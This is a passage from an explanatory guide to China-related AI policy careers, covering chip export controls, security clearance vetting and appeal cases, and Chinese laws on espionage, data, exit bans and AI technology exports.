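- what the chips do, because the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that the exemption ends if a system generates new content

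Much of this work is in the private sector. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Katten warns clients that a supplier will be treated as knowing about a prohibited use if a data centre won't identify its customers. Chip sellers, data-centre operators, lenders and law firms therefore need people who can trace ownership. Some effects have little to do with China. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that lack prior approval.

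Smuggling investigators compare the chips a company bought with the chips it can show it still has. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is under suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make it possible to check one against the other. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If a company has imported 10,000 of them but its data centre never draws more than 6 megawatts, over half of the chips may be switched off, still in boxes or somewhere else. Investigators would need an inspection or shipping records to find out which.

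### Posts at Western AI companies

Threat intelligence analysts at AI companies investigate customers who use a model for hacking, fraud or propaganda. An analyst might start with one account that asks in Chinese for hundreds of posts attacking a Taiwanese politician. The analyst would then look for other accounts with the same payment details, servers or working hours, and search social media for the posts. The company can then ban the whole group and warn other companies. The language of the prompts doesn't prove whether the Chinese government is involved, since many Chinese speakers live outside China and a state hacker can write in English.

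Other staff try to detect copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Engineers look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, especially questions that ask the model to write out its reasoning. They can also check whether a rival's model repeats their own model's rare mistakes. That is weaker evidence than account records, because AI-written text is common online and any developer may have collected it by accident.

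The Decoder said distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest exploits. This is plausible, since American companies block many requests about hacking, which leaves fewer answers about hacking to learn from. The test results alone don't show that Moonshot AI copied anything.

Policy staff at AI companies brief governments on export controls and open-weight models and prepare their employer's position on talks with China. The employer has a commercial interest in the outcome. Tighter chip controls, for example, may be the right policy, but they would also hold back the company's competitors.

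There appears to be no public count of the China-related jobs these companies advertise, as with other work on Chinese AI. Threat intelligence and anti-copying work usually comes under security or engineering, so applicants may want to ask in the interview how much of it concerns China.

### How much Mandarin helps

These ratings are judgements based on what each task involves.

| Work | Value of Mandarin | What it can't replace |
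|---|---|---|
| Testing general or cyber ability | Low; useful for a developer's documentation | Machine-learning engineering, statistics, hacking skills for cyber tests |
| Testing censorship | High, with knowledge of official language | Careful test design and consistent scoring |
| Estimating chip production | Moderate; helps with company filings and the trade press | Knowledge of chip manufacturing; modelling uncertain numbers |
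| Tracing ownership and smuggling | High for Chinese company registers | Export law, corporate records, trade data |
| Threat intelligence | High for Chinese-language cases | Tracing accounts and servers; judging who is responsible |
| Detecting copying | Low to moderate; helps investigate Chinese resellers of account access | Analysis of very large logs; understanding of model training |
| Company policy | Moderate to high | Knowledge of export controls and how models work |

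## How do citizenship, security vetting and past ties to China limit the choice?

Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance, and the British government and the EU institutions keep most sensitive posts for their own citizens. For applicants who meet the citizenship requirement, having close relatives in China is usually a bigger obstacle than having a degree from there. Most of the research, dialogue and technical jobs outside government need no clearance.

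### How a US clearance works

People can't apply for a security clearance themselves; a government agency or a company with a classified contract first offers them a job and then sponsors them. An analyst who reads intercepted Chinese messages needs a clearance, but someone who translates published standards usually doesn't. The same rules cover contractors, consultants and people in "sensitive" posts, where someone could do serious damage even without access to classified information.

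The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, set out the rules for US security clearances. An older executive order generally limits clearances to US citizens, with a narrow exception for foreigners whose special skills a particular project needs. Dual citizens can get a clearance, and their second nationality counts against them only if it conflicts with US interests or they try to hide it.

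The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. It asks about:

- foreign travel in the last seven years
- foreign citizens with whom the applicant has had close or continuing contact in that time, and shares affection, influence, common interests or obligation
- homes and places of study over the last ten years
- the citizenship of close relatives

The form covers contacts such as a former roommate in Beijing who still writes to the applicant every week, but not a shopkeeper they met once. Investigators check the answers and often interview the applicant and people who know them.

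An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as debts, drugs and loyalty. The official is supposed to consider the person's whole life, but "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", so in effect the applicant has to prove that they are a safe choice.

If the Defense Department wants to deny a contractor's employee a security clearance, it sends the employee a statement of reasons. The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes these decisions without the applicants' names. They are the best public evidence of how the rules work, though some agencies, such as the CIA, publish nothing comparable about their applicants.

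### Guideline B, on foreign influence

Guideline B matters most to people with ties to China. It lists nine conditions that can raise a concern. One is contact with a relative, friend or colleague who lives abroad or is a foreign citizen, if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. Others include large investments abroad, failure to report foreign contacts, and sharing a home with someone of any citizenship if that creates the same risk.

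None of the nine conditions mentions study or residence in China by itself, though one covers behaviour abroad that could expose a person to blackmail. Guideline C, on foreign preference, lists taking a job with a foreign government. An American who had worked for a state body such as CAICT would therefore have more to explain than one who had taken a language course in China.

Guideline B also has six mitigating conditions. The examples here are invented.

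| What reduces the concern | Example |
|---|---|
| The applicant is unlikely ever to have to choose between the foreign person and the United States | A Chinese classmate who has since settled in Canada |
| The foreign tie is minimal, or the applicant's American ties are deep and long-standing | Thirty years in Ohio with a spouse, children and a house |
| Contact is both casual and infrequent | A New Year greeting to a former teacher |
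| The contact is US government business, or the agency approved it | A diplomat's meetings with the CAC |
| The applicant promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as the rules require | A contractor who reports an odd offer of paid consulting from Shanghai |
| The foreign money or property is too small or routine to give anyone leverage | $300 left in a student bank account |

### Two applicants who lost on appeal

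The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025) concerns a 30-year-old employee of a defence contractor. He was born in Hong Kong, moved to the United States in 2012, became a citizen and served eight years in the military reserves. His parents, a nurse and an entrepreneur, still lived in Hong Kong and had no links to the Hong Kong or Chinese governments. A judge granted him a clearance, but the government appealed and won.

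His parents were the main reason. The appeal board treats China as a hostile country, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and now considers Hong Kong together with the mainland. Someone with relatives in a hostile country must make a "very strong showing" that they pose no risk. He spoke to his parents several times a month, and the board presumes that contact with close family is not casual. The judge had thought the parents could leave for Britain because of their British overseas status, but the board found no evidence that they would.

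The applicant also owned a flat in Hong Kong, a gift from his grandparents, worth about $350,000, more than four times his American savings of about $80,000. The judge had wrongly treated the flat as a future inheritance. Selling it would probably not have been enough, since his parents would still have lived in Hong Kong. The board had no complaint about his conduct or character.

In the second case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the applicant was a U.S. citizen by birth. He grew up in Taiwan, returned to the United States for college in 2018, and went back to Taiwan in 2023 for about four months of compulsory military service. His retired parents lived in Taiwan, and he called his mother weekly and his father monthly. The board reversed his clearance too. It did not consider these calls infrequent, and he had shown few deep ties to the United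 States beyond a sister in New York.

Americans often study Mandarin in Taiwan to avoid the difficulties of studying in China. This clearance decision shouldn't worry them much, because it was based on the applicant's parents, upbringing and military service, and a language course doesn't create ties like those. But it does show that relatives can cause a problem even if they don't live in a hostile country.

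The same judge had approved both men, and the board criticised him both times for explaining too little. The board could have sent the cases back for a better explanation, but it decided that refusal was the clear outcome.

### Applicants with past study or work in China

By contrast, the judge in *ISCR Case No. 12-04461* (Harvey) granted clearance to an American who had lived in China from 2003 to 2010 and earned a master's degree. The judge noted that the applicant had not been in contact with any citizen and resident of China since leaving. Few China analysts, however, could do their jobs after cutting off everyone they knew there.

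Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, cleared a Spanish-born engineering professor who had co-founded two American companies with Chinese former students. He had visited China two or three times for conferences, most recently in 2019. He had lived in the United States since 2002, disclosed his outside work on the application, and told his university about much of it. One former student had left the first company by the time of the hearing. The professor resigned from two Spanish advisory boards while the case was open.

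Distant relatives in China are easier to explain than parents there. The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 14-00021* (Mendez, 2014) had in-laws and other distant contacts in China but had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years. The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 15-05618* (Matchinski, 2017) was a lifelong American with a father-in-law in China, and neither she nor her husband had regular contact with him. Both succeeded, but under earlier guidelines and when relations with China were better.

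Ending contact with relatives abroad once the vetting process has begun probably won't solve the problem. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026) concerns a Russian-born engineer who had four children and a house in the United States and was active in his church there. He lost because his mother and his wife's parents lived in Russia, and the judge gave him little credit for reducing contact with his relatives there during the process. The case isn't about China, but the board puts both countries in the same category.

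Even successful applicants may wait a long time. The professor applied in July 2023 and got his decision almost three years later. The applicant with parents in Taiwan waited about three and a half years to be refused. *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026) took just over 18 months to end in a refusal over foreign influence. These are all disputed cases, so someone with a simpler history should usually wait less.

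### Does studying in China ruin a government career?

Studying in China probably doesn't ruin a government career, but it can slow one down, and lasting friendships there can cause more trouble than the degree. This judgement is based on the rules and a few cases. There appears to be no public figure for how many applicants who studied in China get a clearance. The published decisions can't provide one because they leave out applicants who were cleared without objection or quietly dropped, and people who never applied.

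Many students avoid going to China because they fear being refused a security clearance, and the same fear makes it harder for agencies to hire. The US-China Education Trust, which consulted the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among others, found that good candidates worry about being refused or having to wait longer. This is good evidence that candidates are worried, but it doesn't show how often clearances are refused or delayed.

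Accounts differ on how much past ties to China matter. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China or close, continuing contact with Chinese citizens could make it harder to get a clearance. 80,000 Hours has also heard that even visiting China might rule people out of some Western government jobs. The professor's case shows that this isn't a general rule for American contractors, although a particular agency may be stricter.

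However, Dennis Wilder, a member of the trust's working group, studied Mandarin in Hong Kong and later became the CIA's deputy assistant director for East Asia. He built his career when the US government was less suspicious of China, so a student today can't count on the same treatment. The Boren Awards, which prepare Americans for federal service, listed China among their preferred destinations but are now suspended for study there.

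Investigators have a reason to ask about time spent studying in China. The trust reports that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students there and recruited a few. Glenn Shriver, who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA. An American court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2011.

Suppose an American applying for a security clearance once spent a year at a Beijing university and still keeps in touch with two classmates, one who teaches mathematics in Toronto and one who works for CAICT. The applicant should list the year of study and any contact close enough to meet the form's definition. The classmate at CAICT is likely to raise more questions, because they live in China and work for a state body. Weekly personal messages would be harder to defend than a short conversation at a conference once a year.

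Keeping a record of addresses, travel dates and close contacts while still in China helps, because these are hard to reconstruct five years later. Honesty matters even more, because leaving a Chinese friend off the form on purpose is a separate ground for refusal under the Security Executive Agent's rules, and refusing to answer investigators truthfully normally ends the application.

### Posts that need no clearance

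80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of posts at Carnegie, CSET, CNAS, GovAI and Brookings to require a clearance. Jobs at newsletters, universities and organisers of unofficial dialogues rarely require one either. At AI companies, most safety researchers don't need a clearance, but staff who work on classified government contracts do. An investigator who traces chip shipments for a law firm can work entirely from public and commercial records.

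Government jobs that don't require a security clearance may still be closed to foreigners. Most US civil service posts require citizenship and some background check even if the work is unclassified, so an applicant should ask about both citizenship and clearance.

### Vetting in Britain and the European Union

Britain has three main levels of national security vetting. For the lowest, a Counter-Terrorist Check, departments usually look for about three years of residence in Britain. They usually look for about five years for a Security Check, which gives regular access to secret material, and about ten for Developed Vetting, which gives access to top secret material. Departments can make exceptions, for example for people who were abroad on government business.

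The residence rule exists mainly because British officials need records they can check, and they can't rely on Chinese police or employers for an honest account of someone's life in Beijing. A British graduate who has just spent two years there has lived in Britain for at most three of the last five years. Even if they have no Chinese friends, they may have to wait or ask for an exception before taking a post that needs a Security Check.

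Britain's nationality rules for ordinary civil service jobs are looser than America's. Irish and Commonwealth citizens can apply for many of these jobs, as can some EU citizens with long-standing rights in Britain. The diplomatic service and the intelligence agencies want British citizens. UK AISI lists the required security checks in each vacancy, and the level may vary by job.

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is a separate Foreign Office check on foreign students and researchers in sensitive technical subjects. Chinese citizens have needed this vetting for postgraduate study in AI since 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. They must get a certificate before applying for a visa. The scheme also covers many researchers on work visas, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan, Singapore and a few other countries. A Chinese student of law or politics usually doesn't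 need a certificate, so a degree in AI policy may be easier to start than one in machine learning.

The European Union leaves vetting to its member states, so an official in Brussels who needs to read information marked EU Confidential or higher gets a clearance from their own country's security authority. The Dutch service, for example, can refuse a clearance if it can't find out enough about an applicant's time in a country with which it doesn't cooperate. With few exceptions, the EU's institutions employ only EU citizens, so Brexit has excluded most British applicants.

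European universities differ in how they check foreign researchers. EU member states agreed on common recommendations for research security in 2024, but these let each country and university choose its own checks. In 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany stopped accepting students funded only by the China Scholarship Council. The source of a Chinese doctoral student's scholarship may therefore matter as much as the research topic.

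### Chinese citizens in the United States

Since June 2020, a US presidential proclamation has barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between its civilian and military sectors. The US government has never published a complete list of these institutions. Graduates of Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which both do military research, are among those most likely to be refused, so a student's choice of undergraduate university may later rule out an American doctorate.

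Policy can also change within months. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students. By September, according to the US-China Education Trust, Trump was hoping for more Chinese students.

Work visas are another obstacle. Most foreign specialists need an H-1B visa, which has an annual limit and a lottery. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit, so a think tank that qualifies may be easier to join than a start-up. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications for people outside the United States. The order was due to expire after a year unless extended, so an applicant may want to ask the employer what it would have to pay now.

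A Chinese citizen who wants to do work that requires a US security clearance must first become a US citizen. People born in China often wait several years for permanent residence, and then usually another five before they can apply for citizenship. The professor whom Hale cleared entered the country in 2002 and became a citizen in 2014. Even after becoming citizens, applicants may face the same problem as the man from Hong Kong if their parents still live in China. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so they would also lose their Chinese citizenship and, with it, most chances of working for a state-linked institute in China.

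Nationality can limit who may do some technical work, even when the work doesn't require a security clearance. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California counts as exporting it to China, and the employer may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. For a Chinese citizen without that status, it is therefore harder to get work designing advanced chips than testing an open-weight model that anyone can download. The 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that such limits can quickly reach foreign AI researchers too.

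### Research security, state laws and suspicion

American universities that take federal research money must report much of their researchers' foreign funding and outside work. Federal agencies also refuse grants to people in foreign talent programmes they consider harmful. A researcher who accepts a paid Chinese talent award may have to choose between the award and American funding.

Some states go further. A 2023 Florida law bars the state's public universities from hiring graduate assistants and researchers from China without special approval. Chinese students challenged the law in court, so applicants should ask the university whether it can currently hire them. The US-China Education Trust reports that public universities in some states have cancelled study trips and stopped ordering books and data from China. As a result, even an American historian of China with no foreign ties can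 lose access to sources.

From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme after complaints that it treated people of Chinese descent unfairly, but some researchers still fear that an ordinary collaboration might later look like a crime.

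The clearance rules forbid discrimination by national origin. An American of Chinese descent whose whole family lives in Chicago should have no more trouble under Guideline B than anyone else, while the lifelong American in Matchinski had to explain a father-in-law in China. In practice, though, Guideline B most affects people who emigrated from China and their children, because they are much more likely to have close relatives there.

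80,000 Hours says that people with close ties to China also face more scrutiny outside the clearance system, and it advises Chinese citizens to think carefully before becoming China analysts at American think tanks. It is hard to know how common discrimination is, because employers rarely admit to rejecting someone out of suspicion. Readers may also attribute a Chinese-born analyst's favourable findings to loyalty to China, and critical findings to a wish to prove loyalty to the United States. Publishing sources and translations in full helps, because readers can then check the work instead of guessing at the analyst's motives.

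### Work for an organisation on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it but doesn't ban people from working for them. A British engineer can legally take a job at Z.ai, for example. But since 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, wherever they do the work.

The list mostly affects what partners can share. An American university may need a licence to send a listed laboratory unpublished code or equipment, even if the project is about safety. Published papers and openly available software are generally outside the rules. Two researchers can therefore often write a public paper together, but they can't share everything they would like while writing it. Many universities avoid the legal work by refusing such collaborations.

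A former employee is not on the list, but the job stays on their record. 80,000 Hours warns that such a job could make a US clearance harder to get. An investigator would probably ask what the person worked on, whether they still talk to colleagues, and whether they own shares. Unsold shares could count as a foreign financial interest under Guideline B. Someone who published all their work on interpretability would have an easier time than someone who can't describe a project because it was secret.

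It is also hard to avoid the risk by checking an employer only once. A researcher who joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2023 couldn't have known that it would be listed two years later. Other American lists matter too. In January 2025, for example, the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, although Tencent denied being one. Anyone who may later want a US government job should check both lists and consider how close the employer is to the Chinese military or police.

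### Paths by citizenship

"Open" means citizenship is no obstacle, though the person may still need a visa. "Restricted" means vetting, visa policy, export rules or employers' caution often get in the way. The ratings for Chinese citizens abroad are for people with no second nationality or permanent residence. The ratings for jobs in China do not account for exit bans and other risks under Chinese law.

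| Path | US citizen | UK or EU citizen | Chinese citizen abroad | Chinese citizen in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government work with a clearance | Open; restricted with close family in China | Closed, with rare exceptions | Closed | Closed |
| British government | Mostly closed | Open to UK citizens after vetting; restricted for EU citizens | Closed | Closed |
| EU institutions | Mostly closed | Open to EU citizens; mostly closed to UK citizens | Closed | Closed |
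| Western think tanks, newsletters and non-profits | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted |
| Safety research at Western AI companies | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted |
| Postgraduate AI study in the US or UK | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted |
| Unofficial dialogues | Open | Open | Open, but travel may be difficult | Restricted if the employer must approve |
| Safety research at Chinese developers and universities | Restricted | Restricted, though the K visa may help | Open | Open |
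| State-linked think tanks in China | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Restricted after long periods abroad | Open |

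## What limits do Chinese laws and authorities set?

Chinese authorities rarely detain foreign scholars, and there appears to be no public case of them detaining a foreigner for research on AI policy. Researchers more often lose access, for example when an embassy refuses a visa, a database blocks foreign users or a professor in Beijing stops answering messages. Chinese colleagues face a greater risk because they remain subject to Chinese law after foreign visitors leave.

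### Espionage, secrets and data

A broader version of China's 2014 Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. The law now covers state secrets, intelligence, and other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests. It doesn't define those interests, so a researcher can't be sure whether it covers an unpublished figure on a developer's chip supply. State security officers can inspect devices and stop suspects from leaving China, and a foreigner they deport can't return for ten years.

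China has detained at least 17 Japanese citizens on spying suspicions since 2014. One was Nobu Iwatani, a historian held for about two months in 2019 after a Chinese institute invited him to Beijing. Another, an executive at the drug company Astellas, was sentenced to three and a half years in prison in 2025. In the case closest to AI, police detained a South Korean engineer in late 2023 who had worked for a Chinese memory-chip maker. An AI policy researcher who reads published rules and meets well-known scholars is in little danger of such detention, but someone who asks engineers about chips, military systems or cyber operations has more reason to worry.

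China's 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added "work secrets", which are matters that are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. An early draft of an AI standard might qualify, but not a draft that TC260 has published for comment. The revision also lets employers restrict foreign travel for a time after someone leaves a job with access to secrets. In 2023 state television reported that a researcher at a state company had gone to prison for six years after passing secrets to foreign clients through a consultancy. Paying a Chinese expert for inside information is therefore much more dangerous than asking about a published paper.

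Two 2021 laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, control what data may leave China. Since 2024, most organisations can send ordinary personal details of fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year without a special procedure, so notes from 40 interviews are far below the limit. Sending sensitive details, such as a person's religion or health, requires a standard contract or a certificate even for a few people. The best-known penalties have been against companies, such as the ride-hailing firm Didi, which paid about $1.2 billion in 2022.

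Under separate rules, foreign organisations that want to survey people in China must use a licensed agency, and social surveys also need approval. In 2023 Beijing fined Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, about $1.5 million for unapproved surveys, after police had detained five of its Chinese employees. A think tank that wants to poll Chinese engineers about AI risk would need to follow these rules even if none of its questions were sensitive.

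### Foreign non-profits

Since 2017, foreign non-profits have had two legal ways to work in mainland China. They can register an office with the police, which requires a Chinese state body as sponsor, or run a temporary project through a Chinese partner, which must file the plans at least 15 days before the project starts. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities fall under different rules, so a university can often hold a workshop with less paperwork than a think tank can.

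Hundreds of foreign non-profits have registered offices in China, mostly for trade, education and charity work. The law requiring them to register gained wider attention in December 2018, when China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst at the International Crisis Group. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said his employer had not registered. Prosecutors later charged Kovrig with spying, and he spent more than 1,000 days in custody. Most observers linked his arrest to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive, so registration would probably not have protected him.

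The law almost certainly affects an organisation that wants to hold its own events in China, but it hardly affects an individual researcher invited by a university to give a talk. Foreign organisers of AI dialogues can partly avoid the problem by working with Chinese hosts, as the Safe AI Forum did in Shanghai.

### Detention and exit bans

China scholars are currently most worried about the case of Min Zin, an American citizen who runs a think tank on Myanmar, his native country. Chinese officers detained him at Kunming airport on 3 June 2026 on his way to an academic conference, even though he had an invitation and a valid visa. He had used the same visa for earlier conferences, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *US designates American held by China as wrongfully detained*.

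China suspects the US scholar Min Zin of espionage. In early December the authorities moved him to a criminal detention centre, which suggests they plan to prosecute him, according to The Standard's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026). His supporters believe they had previously held him under "residential surveillance at a designated location", which allows up to six months of detention without charge. The US government also considers Youlin Chen wrongfully detained. Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist who specialises in detecting North Korean nuclear tests, has been in custody since November 2024.

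NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) found only a few recent national security detentions of Americans. Before Min Zin's arrest, academics and officials told the US-China Education Trust that incidents involving American students and scholars were "extremely rare". Neither source gives a rate, and nobody knows how many scholars visit each year. Both detained men also worked on subjects close to Chinese security interests, so their cases are better evidence of the risk to a specialist in military AI than to someone who compares chatbot rules.

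An exit ban stops a person from leaving China, though they may not be held in custody. Foreigners may be banned from leaving because of a criminal investigation, an unresolved lawsuit or a company's unpaid wages. The legal scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases involving foreigners between 1995 and 2019, including 29 Americans, and many concerned business disputes. The true number is higher because families often keep quiet. Rights groups told Reuters that from a dozen to hundreds of Americans are now unjustly detained or under exit bans in China. That range is too wide to calculate a risk from. A researcher with no business in China is less exposed than an executive there, but family disputes or a relative under investigation can also raise the risk.

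Under China's new exit and entry rules, in force since 15 September 2026, false statements in a visa application can bring an entry ban of one to five years, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. A researcher who writes "tourism" on the form and then spends two weeks interviewing officials takes an unnecessary risk. The Chinese host is responsible for the accuracy of an invitation letter, and an organisation that issues a false one can be fined up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000).

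### The sanctions on MERICS

On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day by sanctioning ten Europeans and four institutions, including the Berlin institute MERICS. The Foreign Ministry accused them of harming China's sovereignty and spreading lies, according to *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing* (Liu, 2021). MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations.

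According to CCAS, an Indian think tank, the sanctions barred their targets and their targets' families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted business with China for them and for associated institutions. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that the ban covered MERICS scholars in general. The institute had more than 30 analysts at the time. A dispute over Xinjiang therefore meant that a MERICS analyst who had written only about AI policy could no longer visit a laboratory in Shanghai.

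China could already refuse a visa to any researcher it disliked, so Steve Tsang of SOAS told Quartz that much of this was "gesture politics". A ban on a whole institute goes further because it also affects new employees who have published nothing and gives Chinese universities a reason to avoid the institute. Directors of 32 European think tanks protested in a joint statement, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

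MERICS kept working from published sources and contacts outside China. In November 2021 an unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador held talks with the institute. The talks reportedly covered ways to withdraw China's sanctions on MERICS, but Lo reports in *China’s olive branch to sanctioned German think tank ‘poorly timed’* that the visit coincided with the EU's decision to extend its own sanctions. MERICS was still hiring technology analysts in 2025 and publishing reports and podcasts in 2026.

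China has since lifted the sanctions on politicians. It removed them for members and committees of the European Parliament in 2025, according to the Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. It lifted them for British members of parliament in January 2026, after Keir Starmer raised their case with Xi Jinping, according to The Independent's *China lifts sanctions on MPs and peers after Starmer’s meeting with Xi*. The restrictions on MERICS remained in May 2025, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025), and no announcement of their removal appears to have followed. Parliaments could offer Beijing a resumption of official exchanges in return, while a research institute has much less to offer.

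Few institutes have faced such sanctions, so a particular AI researcher is unlikely to come under them. But someone who takes a job at MERICS should expect not to visit China while the sanctions last, and should ask whether the ban would end if they left the institute and whether it would also apply to a spouse.

### Databases, company registers and interviews

In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a financial data company, restricted some foreign clients' access to company registration records. Courts also publish far fewer judgments online than they did in 2020. Analysts can still find most AI laws and standards, but it is harder to find out who owns a start-up or whether a local government has sued one.

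Several lawful sources fill part of the gap. Companies that list in Hong Kong must disclose their owners, spending and main risks, so a prospectus from a developer such as Z.ai can provide information that is no longer available from a Chinese register. Technical papers, open-source code and job advertisements show what a company is working on. Libraries in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States hold printed yearbooks, and some data vendors have permission to sell Chinese records abroad. A researcher shouldn't borrow a Chinese friend's login or ask the friend to download and send restricted files, since the friend would bear the legal risk.

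Interviews are harder to replace. SCMP quoted researchers in 2021 who thought online sources couldn't replace personal contact, and China's warnings about foreign spies have since made some institutions less willing to host Americans. The US-China Education Trust found that many Chinese scholars still want to receive visitors, and that people in China know best which topics and archives remain open. Researchers also meet Chinese experts in Singapore or at European conferences, which works well for reaching famous professors but poorly for reaching the junior engineers and local officials who rarely travel.

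### Travel limits on Chinese researchers and founders

In 2026, China began restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of some founders and executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg, which produced the story, relied on unnamed sources and got no response from the industry ministry. The limits seem to apply to selected people, not to everyone who works in AI. Similar rules have long covered nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies.

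A chief scientist from Hangzhou may therefore accept a dialogue organiser's invitation to London in good faith and then be unable to come. The story also suggests that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier, before they become important enough to need permission.

Many Chinese universities and state institutes require staff to get approval before travelling abroad or holding formal meetings with foreigners. Civil servants and employees of state companies have faced tighter limits on private travel and closer questioning about foreign ties since at least 2023, according to Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*. Even contact that looks ordinary can lead to severe penalties. In 2022, police detained Dong Yuyu, a senior journalist at a Party newspaper, and a Japanese diplomat while the two were having lunch in Beijing. Police released the diplomat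 within hours, but a court sentenced Dong to seven years in prison for espionage.

Studying abroad can also rule out some government jobs. Guangdong province, for example, left foreign universities off the list of eligible institutions for its 2025 scheme to recruit promising graduates as officials. Other provinces set their own rules, and many universities and companies still compete for graduates with foreign doctorates. A Chinese student who hopes to work for a ministry can check recent recruitment notices before choosing a degree in Britain or the United States.

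### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 20 November. One part already applies, however, and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign organisation or hand control of it to a foreign owner.

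The draft would require a licence to export the unpublished weights, source code or design of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety

The largest Chinese training runs so far took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first limit, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Only four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters. The third test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count, and a model may qualify by ranking high on a single narrow list.

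If a British university and a Shanghai laboratory wanted to study a large Chinese model together, the draft would treat the common forms of cooperation as follows.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Reading a published paper or using weights already public | No control |
| Using the model through an app or the developer's online service | No control |
| Receiving unpublished weights of a model that meets one of the tests | Licence; possibly automatic for joint research |
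| Running such a model on servers outside China | Licence; possibly automatic if the Chinese company owns the servers |
| Receiving an unpublished tool for finding software flaws, if it is good enough | Licence; possibly automatic for joint research |
| Receiving unpublished AI that writes and disguises attack code above set limits | Prohibited |

The last two rows matter most for safety research. A joint test of dangerous cyber capabilities may need tools that the draft restricts or bans, although the commerce ministry says the controls are meant to keep AI under human control. The draft also covers highly accurate detectors of AI-generated content. Research on a model's reasoning or on definitions of an AI incident should be much easier if the partners use published models.

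Nobody yet knows how quick an "automatic" licence would be. The ministry has promised near-immediate approval. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that China has no such procedure for technology, and that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. That wait would hardly affect a two-year project. Colville is more worried that officials could later use the procedure to delay or block releases. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the ministry also promised easier terms for members of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, so a Brazilian university might eventually get a model more easily than a British one.

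The draft controls technology rather than people, but the new exit rules let the commerce ministry and other agencies stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if they have broken export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The rules set no maximum length for a ban. Officials may also withhold notice if telling the person could harm national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country* (2026). Outlook India wrote that possessing sensitive knowledge is enough for a ban, but the text that National Law Review quotes requires a violation.

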